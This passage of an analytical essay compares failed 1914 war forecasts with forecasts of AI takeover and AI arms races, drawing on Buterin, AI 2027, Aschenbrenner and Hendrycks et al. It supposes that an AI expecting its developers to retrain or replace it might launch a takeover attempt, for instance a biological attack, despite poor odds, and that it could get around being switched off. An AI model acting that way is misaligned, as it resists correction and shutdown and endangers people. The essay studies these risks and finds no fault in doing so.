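Germany failed to win quickly in 1914, but the war still devastated Europe. An attempted AI takeover that failed for similar reasons could also be a catastrophe. Weisiger and O'Hanlon do not discuss this possibility, but Buterin does. He says that an all-out biological attack by an AI would be extremely dangerous even with the defences he recommends.

People could also survive the first attack and lose later. Kokotajlo points out that a power grid able to resist hacking would not be enough to keep France safe in his scenario, because France would also have to beat an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China. The long war after 1914 favoured the Allies partly because they could draw on more of the world's factories and raw materials, an advantage that the AI has by 2030 in *AI 2027*.

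Buterin hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter a powerful AI from attacking. The younger Moltke is a counterexample, because he preferred a long and terrible war to waiting while Germany's position worsened. An AI that was already secure and influential would have more reason to wait. One that expected its developers to retrain or replace it might reason as Moltke did and accept poor odds.

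### The comforting forecasts that failed

Predictions of victory were only some of the predictions that failed in 1914. Schlieffen thought trade and credit were too fragile for a long war, and Bloch thought no government could rationally start a great one. Many Europeans trusted diplomats to settle the crisis. Norman Angell had better grounds for arguing that conquest does not pay, but his argument did not prevent the war.

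Some reassuring claims about AI have a similar form. One is that an AI might hold back because it needs the human economy, and another is that people might notice the danger and switch it off. Both may be right. But the warring governments found ways to keep fighting when normal trade broke down, and an AI might likewise find replacements for the people it depended on.

Someone who distrusts takeover forecasts because military predictions often fail should be equally cautious about predictions that an AI would hold back or that people would stop it in time. This caution doesn't justify believing the worst, since many pessimistic forecasts from before 1914 also failed.

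### How belief in a decisive lead could cause a war

People who warn of an AI takeover have more in common with General von Mudra, who feared a Russian advance across the Oder, than with Schlieffen, who was planning his own side's victory. Mudra's fear was exaggerated, but fears like it made an early attack on France seem necessary in 1914.

A belief that AI will give one country a decisive lead could have a similar effect. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. He thought a lead of only months could plausibly be enough if progress was very fast. He also thought the leader could probably destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy used them.

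In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition won its ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 dead, by Aschenbrenner's figures. But it had first spent months moving troops to the region and weeks bombing Iraq. Its aim was to free Kuwait, and it left Iraq's government in power. The war shows how much a technological advantage can achieve in battle, but the coalition did not attempt anything like the complete dominance he describes.

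Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also think one state might gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but do not mention the local allies and disease that helped Cortés. They expect some rivals to consider sabotage or attacks on data centres before it is too late. German generals reasoned similarly about Russia's military programme.

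Whether a government attacks can depend on how much it believes it would lose if a rival gained a lead. Suppose it thinks the rival has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a lead that would cause it a loss of 100. Sabotage would reduce that chance to 20 per cent but carry a 30 per cent risk of a war causing a loss of 60. Waiting has an expected loss of 50. Sabotage has an expected loss of 38, with 20 from the rival's lead and 18 from war, so the government attacks. Now suppose the rival's project and the risk of war are the same, but the government thinks the lead would cause it a loss of only 40. Waiting then has an expected loss of 20 and sabotage 26, so it waits.

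Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, thinks preventive attack is the most relevant way an AI race could lead to war, but he warns against assuming that every rival would attack. China, for example, might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them. Mueller also thinks leaders' beliefs about advanced AI will matter more than how close it really is. Weisiger similarly thinks military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders expect it to be decisive sooner than the history of war suggests.

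Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will keep the peace by deterring any state from trying to dominate the others. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To make it more stable, they recommend that states warn each other clearly about how they would escalate, be open about their data centres, and build them far from cities. The July crisis is a reason for caution, because Russia's mobilisation first pushed Germany towards negotiation and then helped to end the talks.

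Fear of misaligned AI could lead governments to sabotage rival projects or to stop their own. A state has reason to sabotage a rival's project whether it expects the rival to control a superintelligence or to lose control of one. But a government that thinks nobody can control such an AI also has reason to stop its own project, which would make its rivals safer too. German generals who feared Russia had no comparable option in 1914, because disbanding their army would have left Germany defenceless.
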